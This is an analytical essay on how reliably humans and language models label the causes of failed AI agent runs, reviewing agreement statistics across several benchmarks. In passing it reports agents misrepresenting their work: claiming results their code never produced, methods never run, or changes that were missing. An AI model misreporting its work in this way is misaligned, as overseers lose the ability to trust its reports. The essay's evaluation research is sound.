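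The experts also had a broader task than the Who&When annotators, since they had to mark every incorrect action, including repetitions of the same failure. A run can contain six incorrect actions but only one decisive mistake. In *TRAJDEBUG*, annotators found an average of 7.6 errors per run across 50 failed runs, and the agents later repaired 62% of the non-critical ones. One disagreement can also produce many disputed steps. For example, an expert who objects to starting with code may mark five coding steps in a row. MP-Bench is therefore good evidence that experts disagree about what counts as a mistake, but weaker evidence that failed runs have several decisive steps.

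### Ranking the diagnoses

In and colleagues keep every step that at least one expert marked and rank the steps by the share of experts who marked them. A developer would start with the steps that all three experts marked, which count as failures from every perspective, and give lower priority to steps that only one marked.

The ranking is more informative than a single label. But if the argument for it is that a lone expert can have a legitimate perspective, it isn't obvious why that expert's diagnosis should come last. The expert may also be the only one who noticed a subtle bug, and the ranking would put that bug alongside matters of taste. The researchers had a language model merge the experts' reasons into one summary per step, so the ranking does not show which reasons belong together.

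They then tested whether language models could reproduce the human rankings. They asked each model for a diagnosis three times, with settings that made its answers vary, and ranked the steps by how many answers included them. They scored the rankings with nDCG, which is 1 when the steps with the most human marks come first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs and 0.79 on the runs of the automatically assembled teams, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. Combining answers from three different models did slightly better, scoring up to 0.50 and 0.82.

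In and colleagues conclude that repeated samples recover the diagnoses of different experts, and argue that earlier tests underestimated models by accepting only one answer. On Who&When, the best method had found the labeled step in just 14.2% of runs. However, In and colleagues use nDCG, which gives partial credit, so their result is hard to compare with that exact-step accuracy. Their version of nDCG also gives the most weight to steps that all three experts marked, so a model can score well by finding the undisputed errors.

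Varying the answers also made little difference. At the minimum variation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.587 overall, compared with 0.592 at the usual setting, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.552 at both settings. If the samples had reflected different perspectives, removing most of the variation should have lowered the scores more. More likely, one answer already lists many of the same errors as the others, since the prompt asks for every error in the run.

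### Overlooked errors

A skeptic can explain the MP-Bench split by missed errors instead of differences in perspective. Suppose that every step the experts marked was a real error, that one in nine of those steps was so obvious that all three experts saw it, and that each expert had a one-in-three chance of noticing any other error. Of the marked steps, 16% would then be marked by all three experts, 28% by two, and 56% by only one, which is almost exactly the observed split.

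Screened experts who spent about a minute on each step seem unlikely to have missed two thirds of the less obvious errors, so missed errors probably don't explain all of the disagreement. But the counts can't show how much of it they do explain. It would help to have the same expert label some runs again a month later. If an expert's own labels changed as much as they differ from a colleague's, the differences between experts would be weak evidence that they have different perspectives.

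### The same critique under different names

A small experiment in Atla's *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025) suggests that the categories are the problem. Atla sells tools for evaluating agents, and the blog post promotes a system that writes free-text critiques of traces, so the company had an interest in showing that critiques work better than fixed categories.

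Atla compared two ways of labeling failed traces from Tau-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Expert annotators went step by step through about 50 traces, with about 700 steps in total. In both methods, they marked each erroneous step. In the first, they also wrote a critique in their own words, and in the second, they chose an error type from a fixed list.

| Judgment | Krippendorff's alpha |
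|---|---|
| Which steps contain an error | 0.865 |
| Error type, chosen from the fixed list | 0.094 |
| Error type, after sorting the critiques into categories | 0.759 |

The annotators agreed very well on where the errors were, but hardly better than chance on what to call them. Their critiques were similar in meaning even when their labels differed. For example, two annotators might both write that an agent promised a refund without reading the refund policy, but one might label this a failure to follow instructions and the other a failure to verify. They have made the same diagnosis and need a better list of categories.

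Atla's result supports the codebook view more than the view that one trace can have several correct diagnoses. An alpha of 0.094 is very low, but the first MAST codebook reached a kappa of only 0.24 before its revision, and Atla reports no attempt to clarify its definitions and try again. The company prefers to let categories emerge from the critiques, partly because a fixed list becomes outdated when the agent changes.

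The 0.759 figure is also less impressive than it looks, because Atla does not say how many annotators took part, who sorted the critiques or how many categories there were. If one person or one model did all the sorting, the figure shows only that this sorter found the critiques similar. Two people sorting separately might have disagreed about the categories as much as the annotators did. The experiment shows fairly convincingly that the fixed list was bad, but it does not show that critiques remove the problem of naming.

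*TRAJDEBUG* found the same pattern on tasks from a successor to Tau-Bench. Fleiss' kappa was 0.91 for the critical step but only 0.41 for the category of information that the mistake contradicted, such as the task instructions or an earlier observation. The annotators had seen suggestions from three models, which may have raised their agreement.

### Tasks with explicit rules

Atla asked experts to mark every erroneous step, as did In and colleagues for MP-Bench. Atla's annotators reached an alpha of 0.865 on location, but the MP-Bench split implies a kappa below 0.48. The difference may come from the tasks. Written policies determine much of what a customer-service agent should do, while an agent answering a research question can choose among many approaches.

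One airline case in *TRAJDEBUG* shows how a policy can settle a diagnosis. A customer with a budget of $200 wanted to upgrade a return trip to business class, but upgrading both flights would have cost $408. At step 25 the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, which was impossible because airline policy required the same cabin class for every flight in a reservation. The agent then proposed splitting the payment in a way the system did not support, and repeatedly tried a gift card the system had already rejected. It had also left a $30 insurance fee out of its earlier calculations. The human annotators chose step 25, the natural choice given the policy, but an annotator who didn't have the policy might reasonably have blamed the payment attempts or the arithmetic.

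This is some evidence for the perspectives view, whose supporters would expect annotators to disagree more when the task leaves the right course of action open. Coding falls in between, because tests determine whether the result is right but leave the method open. *TRAJDEBUG* reports a kappa of 0.67 for the critical step in long coding runs, after dropping 24 of the original 110 runs because no two annotators chose the same step. Two annotators in *TrajAudit* (2026) reached 0.78 on coding runs. That study also re-ran agents after correcting the chosen step, but notes that a success does not prove the step was the only cause. These studies differ in their instructions and annotators as well as their tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would have the same annotators label both kinds of task.

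### Asking annotators about one another's reasons

Written reasons could help separate oversights from real differences of opinion. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried this on a much simpler task: deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators gave each of 500 pairs of statements one or more labels and wrote a sentence to explain each label. At least a month later, each annotator read all 1,933 explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

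In one pair, the first statement was that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the annotators had to decide whether it followed that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered yes, but everyone, including that annotator, later rejected the explanation given for this answer. Two said the text gives no maximum, which everyone accepted. Another saw a contradiction because the text mentions cents and not dollars. That annotator later withdrew the explanation, although two colleagues found it reasonable.

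Annotators stood by 89% of their explanations. Removing the labels they withdrew raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only labels whose explanations at least two of the three colleagues accepted raised it to 0.69. Some of this increase is automatic, because the filter removes unpopular labels. But real variation remained. Pairs had an average of 1.50 different labels after the annotators' own corrections and 1.28 after their colleagues' judgments. The researchers had chosen pairs on which earlier annotators disagreed, so these figures are weak evidence of how common such variation is in general. But they show that the same data can contain both careless labels and several defensible ones.

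Researchers could do the same with failed agent runs. In the earlier example, researchers would show the second analyst the first one's objection to starting with code. If the second analyst replies, "I hadn't noticed that they skipped the search", the disagreement came from an oversight. If the reply is, "I saw that, and code was a sensible way to start", the analysts have different standards. If both analysts name the same mistake and the same ideal action but choose different categories, the codebook needs revision.

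Much of the material for such a test already exists, because the experts who labeled MP-Bench wrote down their reasons and ideal actions. But In and colleagues don't report asking the experts to judge one another's reasons. Until someone does, it will be unclear how much of the 56.1% reflects different perspectives. In the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, each annotator spent about 15 hours judging, compared with 26 labeling. At the same ratio, judging all of MP-Bench would take each expert about 66 hours.

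Even a reason that every colleague accepts may be wrong. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that a careful human annotator put most labels at points where the agent's measured chance of success had already fallen or did not change. It would be safer to call several diagnoses reasonable, rather than correct, until someone has tested them.

### Discarding disagreement or keeping it

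Most projects need one label per trace and discard the samples or answers that do not fit. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how agents respond to risk, had three people label each sample independently, then dropped four samples because more than one label was defensible and four more because the scenario was ambiguous. *ReCast* (2026) had three language models name the root-cause step in each of 1,496 failed runs. They agreed unanimously on 766 runs and by two to one on 346, and the other 384 went to manual review. When the vote was two to one, the dissenting model's answer had no effect on the final label, whether it was wrong or a good alternative diagnosis.

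Both methods make failures look more clear-cut than they are. Dropping samples does this most, because a model is then never tested on an ambiguous case. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends the verdict "unresolved" when the evidence can't distinguish among plausible causes. That is sensible when something is missing from the trace, but less suitable for the analysts who disagree about starting with code. They have all the evidence they need and would give the developer different advice, so the developer would learn more from seeing both recommendations.

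### When agreement statistics are appropriate

Qualitative researchers have long debated whether to calculate agreement at all. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, reviewed papers from two conferences on how people use computers and found that only about one in nine qualitative papers reported an agreement statistic. They consider the omission reasonable in many cases. When researchers are still developing their categories, differences in interpretation can lead to better ideas, and pressure to agree can make the analysis less sensitive to detail. Grounded theory, the method behind MAST, rarely if ever requires a coefficient, because its categories are only a step toward a theory.

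McDonald and colleagues recommend an agreement statistic when annotators apply a predetermined set of categories, divide a large collection among themselves, or report how often each category occurs. Most research on agent failures does at least one of these. Cemri and colleagues could have developed their categories without calculating kappa, but they needed it once they published the percentage for each failure category. Researchers who publish such percentages can't defend a low kappa by saying that every annotator's perspective is valid.

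McDonald and colleagues also distinguish reliability, in which people independently give the same label, from agreement reached through discussion. The consensus in Who&When is agreement in this sense, so it does not show that three other experts would choose the same steps. McDonald and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no labels usually need only one annotator because they are easy to assign. This advice seems too relaxed, because the experts who labeled MP-Bench answered a yes-or-no question about every step, and most of the steps they marked were marked by only one expert.

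Researchers who want to keep several diagnoses still need to measure agreement, but they can check whether annotators accept one another's labels as reasonable rather than whether they chose the same label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that at least two of three fellow annotators accepted 83% of the explanations, even though alpha for the original labels was only 0.35. A similar figure for agent traces would show how many of the competing diagnoses other experts consider reasonable.

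## The view that a language model can take over the labeling

Refining a codebook and having experts judge one another's diagnoses both take a lot of expert time. *MAD*, the dataset that accompanies MAST, contains 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems, and few teams could have people read them all. Supporters of automatic labeling propose having people label a small sample and a language model label the rest.

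Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, had OpenAI models name the behaviors in agent traces for less than four cents per trace, and usually less than one. They estimated that a human annotator would cost $3.33 per trace, assuming eight minutes of work at $25 an hour. *TRAIL*'s annotators took about four to five times that long, so the real difference in cost is probably larger.

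A model may also be more consistent than a team of people. People may rely on unwritten conventions, as the MAST annotators perhaps did, whereas a model gets its instructions from a prompt that other teams can copy and run on their own traces. If the codebook changes, as MAST's did, the model can relabel the whole corpus without people having to read everything again. But a model that misapplies a definition may repeat the mistake in every trace, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

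### The usual procedure

Researchers first build a codebook by hand and revise it until people agree on how to apply it. They put the definitions into a prompt, often with some labeled examples, and ask the model which categories apply to a trace. They then run the model on traces that people have already labeled and compare the two sets of labels. If the labels match well enough, the model labels the remaining traces. The comparison should use held-out traces that were not used to develop the codebook or as examples in the prompt, because otherwise it partly measures how well the model copies answers from its prompt.

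*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) follows this procedure for agents that carry out research projects and write up the results. Three experts separately labeled 50 of 800 traces, then revised the codebook until they reached a consensus. A model annotator labeled all 800, and the researchers compared its labels with human ones. An agent may report a result that its code never produced or a method that it never ran, so the annotator had to check each write-up against everything else the agent had produced. The annotator is therefore also an agent and can fail in some of the same ways.

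### How well MAST's annotator did

MAST's model annotator was o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in late 2024. Its kappa against human labels was 0.58 when the prompt contained no examples and 0.77 when it did. With examples, its precision was 0.833, so humans had also marked five in six of the failures it marked. Its recall was 0.77, so it found about three quarters of the failures that humans had marked. The model and the humans agreed on 94% of all decisions.

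Cemri and colleagues then used the annotator for most of *MAD*. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, a copy of the data, contains 1,242 traces labeled by o1. *MAD* has 400 more traces, the same number that came from systems running on open-weight models, so the Stanford copy may leave those out.

The table below is a reconstruction of the second test, not published data. Its counts are the smallest whole numbers that fit the published precision and recall, with enough cases where both labelers marked a failure absent to fit the accuracy and kappa.

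| | Humans marked it | Humans did not |
|---|---|---|
| o1 marked it | 10 | 2 |
| o1 did not | 3 | 69 |

Here o1 marks 12 of 84 possible failures and the humans mark 13. Chance agreement is (12/84 × 13/84) + (72/84 × 71/84) = 0.7466, so kappa is (0.9405 − 0.7466) / (1 − 0.7466) = 0.765. Doubling every count in the table would also fit the published figures, but the human labels came from the third round of the MAST study, which apparently covered only 85 decisions (five traces and 17 categories). Adding one decision where o1 and the humans both mark no failure would bring the total to 85 and leave all the rounded figures unchanged.

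This result was the basis for having o1 assign more than 17,000 yes-or-no labels. If the reconstruction is right, the result depends on only 13 positive labels. Kappa would have been 0.65 if o1 had missed two more failures, and 0.87 if it had found two of the three it missed. A 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 50% to 92%. Researchers can correct failure counts for an annotator's misses and false alarms, but only if they know those rates much more precisely than this. With 13 positive labels across 17 categories, at least four categories had no human-labeled positive case on which to test o1.

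The improvement from adding examples is just as uncertain. A kappa of 0.58 could correspond to 8 failures found by both, 4 false alarms, 5 misses and 67 agreed absences. The examples would then have helped o1 find two more failures and avoid two false alarms. One would expect this improvement if MAST's definitions depend on unwritten conventions, since examples can convey what a definition leaves out, but a net change of four labels is weak evidence.

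Cemri and colleagues released the human-labeled traces as a separate file, so anyone can test a newer model on them. Current models are far more capable than o1 and might well do better. But the human labels cover only 19 traces, so even a perfect score would leave the rarer categories almost untested.

### What other checks covered

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked more traces. They gave two coding agents different features to add to the same software. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other, and the researchers then merged and tested the code. GPT-5 labeled every failed run, about 2,700 judging by the published success counts. It chose a main symptom from a list of ten and could add secondary ones. It could attribute a failure to poor coordination only with explicit evidence from the agents' conversation. Otherwise, it had to treat the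 failure as one agent's faulty code.

Human experts independently labeled 50 randomly chosen runs with the same rubric, and their labels matched GPT-5's on 48. That is 96% agreement, with a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 99%. Khatua and colleagues give no kappa, but with ten symptoms to choose from, chance agreement is probably low and correcting for it would change little.

The result is surprisingly good, given that some of the symptoms are hard to tell apart. In the example of a *broken commitment*, an agent said it had added two parameters, but one was missing after the merge. In the example of an *unverifiable claim*, an agent said it had added a parameter, but its partner had no way to check, and the change could vanish in the merge. Two people could easily label these cases differently, and Khatua and colleagues don't report how often two people agreed. They also don't explain what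 counted as a match. If the experts' symptom only had to appear somewhere among GPT-5's main and secondary labels, 96% would be much easier to reach.

The check covered only the symptoms. Khatua and colleagues thought the underlying causes needed deeper interpretation, so they read 50 failed runs themselves. They attributed 42% to an agent's wrong expectations about its partner, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication. They also used a separate model annotator to find faulty messages, such as unanswered questions. They told it to report a problem only if at least two exact quotations made it undeniable, and to report at most one problem per conversation. These instructions should prevent many false alarms but cause more misses, so the counts are probably too low. The 50-run check did not cover this annotator.

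*MASIF* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to go through 1,828 multi-agent traces step by step, 1,048 of them from the MAST collection, and flag "implicit failures". Two people then audited 45 of the traces for failures the model had missed. They found 21 in 11 of the traces, about a quarter of those audited. Only five of the 21 were found by both auditors, which suggests that a third auditor would have found more.

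Some projects don't report any check of their labels. In the blog post *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to 310 traces of an agent that investigates faults in computer systems. Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure categories when the agent ran on Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 on Kimi-K2 and 5.3 on GPT-OSS-120B. The team concludes that Gemini tends to fail because of one isolated problem, while the other models' errors accumulate. The team doesn't say who or what assigned the labels, or whether anyone compared them with human labels. Some of MAST's creators took part, so the labels probably came from a model annotator.

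Even if this annotator was the one with a kappa of 0.77, that figure came from multi-agent systems, whereas this study apparently used a single agent for a different kind of work. The step-repetition label looks doubtful, because the annotator applied it to more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. Sebin and colleagues explain that an agent may need to query the same metric several times to see whether a fix has worked. But MAST's category covers only unnecessary repetition, so a useful second query should not get the label. Reading ten of the traces could have shown whether Kimi-K2 also repeated steps needlessly or the annotator marked all repetition.

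Labeling errors may also explain part of the differences between models. A mismatch between reasoning and action appears in 94% of the GPT-OSS-120B traces but 31% of the Gemini traces. Occasional random errors could not produce such a gap, but a systematic error could contribute to it, because an annotator has more chances to find a mismatch when a model writes more reasoning into its trace.

### Letting models write the codebook

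People wrote the codebook in all these studies. Lu and colleagues automate this step too with AutoTraceGT, a system that imitates grounded theory, the method behind MAST. One model reads each trace in segments and gives each episode a short name, backed by a quotation. The name should describe a kind of behavior. For example, if an agent requests the same directory three times, the prompt gives "re-examines same ground without advancing" as a better name than "requests directory listing repeatedly".

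A second model groups the names from a batch of 30 traces into categories. A third model compares these with the existing codebook and merges, splits or adds categories as needed. The process stops after two consecutive batches with few additions. On coding traces, a category for failed edits started with 9 supporting episodes and had 84 by the tenth version of the codebook, after absorbing ten similar proposals. A complete codebook cost between $0.74 and $1.91.

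Lu and colleagues evaluated the results by comparing them with categories that experts had written for the benchmarks ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home), GAIA (research questions), and WebShop (online shopping). They used GPT-5 to determine whether two descriptions referred to the same failure.

| Benchmark | Expert categories that AutoTraceGT recovered | AutoTraceGT categories with an expert counterpart | Traces whose expert explanation fits an AutoTraceGT category |
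|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 75.0% | 60.0% | 82.4% |
| GAIA | 73.7% | 63.2% | 58.0% |
| WebShop | 90.9% | 88.9% | 87.9% |

The counts behind these percentages are unclear. Lu and colleagues list 15, 11 and 10 expert categories, but none of the percentages in the first column corresponds to a whole number of those categories.

Two graduate students checked GPT-5's decisions on 100 pairs of categories. The kappa between the students was 0.74, and their kappas with GPT-5 were 0.66 and 0.76. Of the eight pairs on which both students disagreed with GPT-5, seven were matches that it had rejected, so the table may understate the overlap. The students also reviewed 17 categories without an expert counterpart. They considered all of them real behaviors and agreed that 14 were related to failure. In one of the new categories, from GAIA, an agent announces a change of plan and then carries on as before.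 In the expert list, each failure belonged to a single part of the agent, such as planning, and there was no place for a failure between planning and action.

This is good evidence that models can propose sensible categories, but much weaker evidence that they can assign them to traces, because the students compared definitions and did not label traces. The GAIA codebook recovers 74% of the experts' categories but fits only 58% of their explanations for individual traces, so some of the categories it misses are probably common. Lu and colleagues recommend treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review.

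### Requiring models to agree

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) adds an agreement test. Its method, AdaMAST, generates a codebook for a single agent system from that system's traces. It sorts the categories into problems with the system as a whole, with a particular role, and with knowledge of the subject. For competitive programming, for instance, a subject category might cover choosing the wrong type of algorithm.

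Four model annotators then test the codebook on five held-out traces. They look for errors separately and keep those that at least two of them found. They place each error in an area, assign it a category, and discuss disagreements about categories for up to two rounds. AdaMAST accepts the codebook if the annotators' mean pairwise kappa for the areas is at least 0.75 and a measure of coverage reaches 0.70. Otherwise it merges, adds or relabels categories and tries again, for up to five rounds.

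This threshold can filter out codebooks that are too vague for models to apply. Cemri and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that passing it shows that a codebook is used consistently, not that its categories are correct. Even as a test of consistency, it is less strict than it sounds, because two annotators who choose different categories in the same area count as agreeing, and one of the codebooks has 30 categories in three areas. The annotators also decide together which errors to keep before they classify them, so disagreement about whether something was an error may not be counted in kappa.

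Repeated attempts make the threshold easier to pass by luck, especially when each attempt uses only five traces. Suppose a mediocre codebook has a 30% chance of passing on any given set of five traces, and the revisions don't improve it. Its chance of passing at least once in five rounds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

Models can agree with each other more than they agree with experts, as a comparison with *TRAIL*'s expert labels shows. Four models labeled 117 GAIA traces with a codebook that AdaMAST had written without access to the expert labels. A label counted if at least two models chose it. The kappa between these labels and the experts' was 0.725 for three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system errors), but only about 0.34 for *TRAIL*'s 20 specific categories. Yet after one round of discussion, pairs of models agreed with each other on specific categories at 0.587 to 0.794, which on its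 own would have made the specific labels seem fairly reliable. Part of the gap may come from translating AdaMAST's 29 categories into *TRAIL*'s 20, since a poor translation would affect all four models in the same way.

Agreement with the experts also depends on how many votes a label requires. In a simpler version of the test, without discussion or a requirement to cite evidence, kappa for the broad areas was 0.68 when one model's vote was enough, 0.50 with two votes and 0.31 with three. Researchers who combine several model annotators should therefore choose the voting rule before they see the human labels.

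The usefulness of a model's labels is poor evidence of their accuracy, though a supporter could reply that they only need to be useful. In one experiment by Cemri and colleagues (2026), a coding agent solved 25 of 50 tasks without pausing to review its work, 30 when it wrote free-form criticism, 34 when it checked for MAST's categories and 35 when it checked for AdaMAST's. In another experiment, they used failure categories to help choose the best of five attempts at each task. With all three agents they tested, a codebook written for mathematics olympiad problems did at least as well as the one written for the tasks themselves. They explain that the selection software can ignore unhelpful categories and rely on general features of the trace. Useful labels may be enough for an engineer who wants better results, but their usefulness gives a researcher no reason to trust the published frequency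 of each failure.

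## Do published coefficients measure independent agreement?

Supporters and critics of all three views cite agreement figures, which readers usually take to mean that two people labeled the same traces separately and chose the same labels. That is roughly what happened in *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents in which the authors did all the labeling. For each failed run, they started from the failing test and traced back through the decisions that led to it until they reached the earliest one responsible. Two annotators independently labeled a random 15% of the traces, and their Cohen's kappa for identifying that decision was 0.73. The authors also sorted the failures into six types, but they report no agreement figure for those.

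In other studies, a second person checks finished labels, or two people correct the same draft. Their figures are often higher than 0.73, but they don't measure how well annotators agree when they label independently.

### Checking someone else's labels

Deshpande and colleagues report "high inter-annotator agreement" for *TRAIL* but give no coefficient. Their evidence is a review of 63 traces that annotators had already labeled. The reviewers changed 25 of the 444 spans from SWE-Bench (5.63%) and 37 of the 697 spans from GAIA (5.31%).

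Reviewing is much easier than labeling. An annotator who starts with an unlabeled trace has to notice the error, choose a span and pick one of more than 20 categories. A reviewer sees the error, span and category already marked, with a written justification, and only has to decide whether something is wrong enough to change. A reviewer who would have chosen another category may still leave a defensible label alone, which counts as agreement in a review but would be a disagreement in double labeling. A reviewer who approved every label without reading the traces would produce a revision rate of zero, which looks like perfect agreement.

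The percentages also depend on counting every span, including those with no error. In the published data, 39% of GAIA spans and 19% of SWE-Bench spans contain an error. If the same was true of the reviewed traces and reviewers changed only spans that already had a label, they changed about 14% of the labeled spans from GAIA and 30% of those from SWE-Bench. Few readers would call a 30% revision rate high agreement, though both estimates are rough. Some changes probably added a label to an unmarked span, and the reviewed traces were unusual in length, averaging 21 spans on GAIA (8 in the published data) and 15 on SWE-Bench (33 in the published data).

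A third of the SWE-Bench revisions concerned Resource Abuse, the category for needlessly repeated tool calls. Annotators have to decide how much repetition is too much, so one would expect two independent annotators to differ here.

### Problems in the published *TRAIL* labels

*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with the published labels and gives an example of each.

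In one trace, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The annotator marked the error on the tool's span, where the call failed, at steps 4 and 5, but on the language model's span, which produced the bad arguments, at steps 6 and 7. The impact rating also changed, from medium at step 5 to low at step 6. Either location is reasonable, but a method that always picks the model's span would disagree with the annotator half the time on this trace.

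The second problem is that categories overlap. *TRAIL* defines Goal Deviation as deviating from the task, and Instruction Non-compliance as failing to perform the task and doing something else instead. In one trace, an agent skipped a planned search and answered from its own knowledge. The annotator gave that span both labels, so one mistake counts as two errors.

In the third, more serious example, an annotator labeled a web search as Resource Abuse because the agent had supposedly called the tool repeatedly with an empty string. The agent searched only twice, both times with a real query. The first query was too specific, and the error message suggested a broader one, which the agent then tried successfully. The annotator's description would fit the malformed scrolling calls from the first example much better, so the annotator may have seen a real error and attached it to the wrong call.

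Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, a company that makes evaluation software, and they tested their own product on *TRAIL*, so they had some interest in finding faults in its labels. They also chose their examples and give no error rate, so their three cases among 841 labeled errors are weak evidence of how common such problems are. *AgentCompass* (2025), which describes another evaluation system, scored it against *TRAIL*'s labels but also looked for valid errors that the annotators had missed. Deshpande and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

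The examples show that a review can miss gaps in the codebook. A reviewer who sees a formatting error marked on a failed tool call will probably accept it, and will also accept the same error marked on the model's span two steps later. If two people had labeled from scratch and chosen different locations, their disagreement would have shown them that the codebook needed a rule.

### Voting on drafted labels

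*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that diagnose outages in applications made up of many small services. For most of the labels, one annotator wrote a draft with the help of a language model or another program. Two reviewers then independently accepted or rejected each draft, and a senior author settled disagreements. The researchers state that their coefficients measure agreement on these accept-or-reject decisions.

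| What the reviewers judged | Drafts | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The path along which a fault spread | 500 | 97.4% | 0.59 |
| The purpose of an agent's query | 1,000 | 98% | 0.73 |
| The failure categories of a run | 180 | 97.2% | 0.53 |

For the failure categories, 97.2% agreement means that the reviewers disagreed on 5 of the 180 drafts. A kappa of 0.53 then implies that they both rejected 3 and both accepted 172. So the coefficient depends on the eight drafts that at least one reviewer rejected. If both reviewers had rejected one of the five disputed drafts, kappa would have been 0.66.

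After adjudication, 95.6% of the drafts stood, which is again 172, so the senior author must have sided with the reviewer who rejected the draft in all five disputes. By this standard, eight drafts were faulty, and the reviewers caught an average of 5.5 each. This suggests that people who vote on drafts tend to be lenient.

The kappa of 0.53 measures whether the reviewers rejected the same drafts. Neither it nor the 97.2% figure shows how often two people would choose the same failure categories. Kappa could be near zero even if almost every draft was right and the few rejections were mistakes, and it could be 1 even if both reviewers accepted many labels that neither would have chosen.

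In another part of the study, two researchers independently coded all 154 failed runs of one agent and assigned identical sets of codes to 144 of them (93.5%). Matching sets is a much harder test than voting, because a run could receive several of at least ten codes, and a single difference counted as a disagreement. If disagreements were spread evenly and independently over ten codes, the two researchers would have agreed on 99.3% of the individual decisions.

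That is very high for failure categories. The two researchers who did the coding had also developed the codebook together by reading failed runs. They describe the test as "recoding", so they had probably discussed many of these runs before, which helps explain the high agreement. Cemri and colleagues drew fresh traces for each test of MAST to avoid this problem.

### When a language model writes the draft

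For *Failure as a Process*, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run and quoted supporting evidence. Two of the four human annotators then read the run's full trace, checked the evidence and finalized the labels separately. Kappa was 0.83 for the root cause, which had nine options. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for nearby steps, was at least 0.94 for three points in the run: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The researchers double-labeled all 1,184 failed runs, far more than most studies do.

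Both annotators started from the same draft, however. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each annotator adopts the draft label without forming a separate opinion in a share *a* of the runs, and otherwise labels as if there were no draft. Suppose also that the draft agrees with each annotator about as often as the annotators would agree with each other. If κ₀ is the kappa they would reach without a draft, the observed kappa is

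κ = 1 − (1 − a²)(1 − κ₀)

The term a² is the chance that both annotators adopt the draft and so always agree. If κ₀ is 0.60, the observed kappa is 0.70 when each annotator adopts the draft half the time and about 0.83 when each adopts it three quarters of the time.

In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators assigned topics to transcripts, some with a language model's suggestions and some without. The average match between their labels and the model's was 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. The study concludes that the experts became anchored to the model's answers. Some of the increase may have been useful, since a suggestion can remind an annotator of a topic that is in the transcript, but two annotators who see the same suggestions are still not independent.

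The suggestions closed about half of the gap between 43.9% and complete agreement, which corresponds to an *a* of 0.49. If the annotators in *Failure as a Process* relied on the draft to the same extent, their kappa of 0.83 for root causes would have been about 0.78 without it. The effect would be larger if both annotators tended to rely on the draft for the same runs, such as the longest ones. If they relied on it for exactly the same runs, *a*² in the formula would become *a*, and kappa without the draft would have been about 0.67.

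Correcting for anchoring of this size would lower the figure noticeably without making it worthless. But labeling topics in transcripts is a different task, and anchoring could be stronger for agent traces because they take much longer to read and the draft comes with evidence that makes it more persuasive. It could also be weaker, because the annotators were told to read the whole trace and verify the evidence.

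*TRAJDEBUG*, whose annotators also saw suggestions from models, tries to measure anchoring by comparing each model's proposed critical step with the step most annotators finally chose. The match rate varied considerably between models and types of task. A low rate is evidence that annotators did not simply follow that model, but a high rate could mean either that they deferred to the model or that the model was right.

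Separating these explanations requires annotators who see no suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), five crowdworkers labeled each of 200 quotations without help. In three other conditions, workers saw a list of suggested tags, the same list with a note that the tags came from AI, or the suggested label highlighted in color. For agent traces, two conditions would probably be enough, one with a draft and one without. Two annotators would need about 67 hours combined to label 50 randomly chosen runs from *Failure as a Process* without a draft, if each run took the 40 minutes that *TRAIL*'s annotators needed for a coding trace. Researchers could then compare the kappas from the two conditions.

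### High agreement with a kappa near zero

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the reasoning of agents working on scientific problems. The model gave each message a label, such as hypothesis, test or evidence, and drew links between messages, for example from a hypothesis to the test that examined it. Three experts then judged whether the labels and links in 25 traces were correct. On average, two experts agreed on 92.6% of their judgments, but kappa was only 0.067.

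The researchers attribute the low kappa to the fact that nearly all the labels were correct, and they prefer a prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) of 0.853. PABAK replaces the chance agreement in Cohen's formula with the value it would have if both annotators used all the categories equally often. With two categories this value is 0.5, so

PABAK = (p_o − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2p_o − 1

where p_o is the observed agreement. Agreement of 92.6% gives 0.852, which differs from the published value only by rounding. With two categories, PABAK is just percent agreement on a different scale and contains no further information. The two are also easy to confuse. One passage in the appendix gives 92.6% as the PABAK value, which would correspond to agreement of 96.3%.

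For the rare category in the first section's worked example, where Cohen's kappa was 0.29, PABAK is 0.84. An annotator who always answered no would have a PABAK of 0.88 with annotator A.

The individual pairs of experts show what the adjustment hides. The published percentages make it possible to reconstruct how two of them judged 433 links:

| | Second expert accepted | Second expert rejected |
|---|---|---|
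| First expert accepted | 376 | 1 |
| First expert rejected | 56 | 0 |

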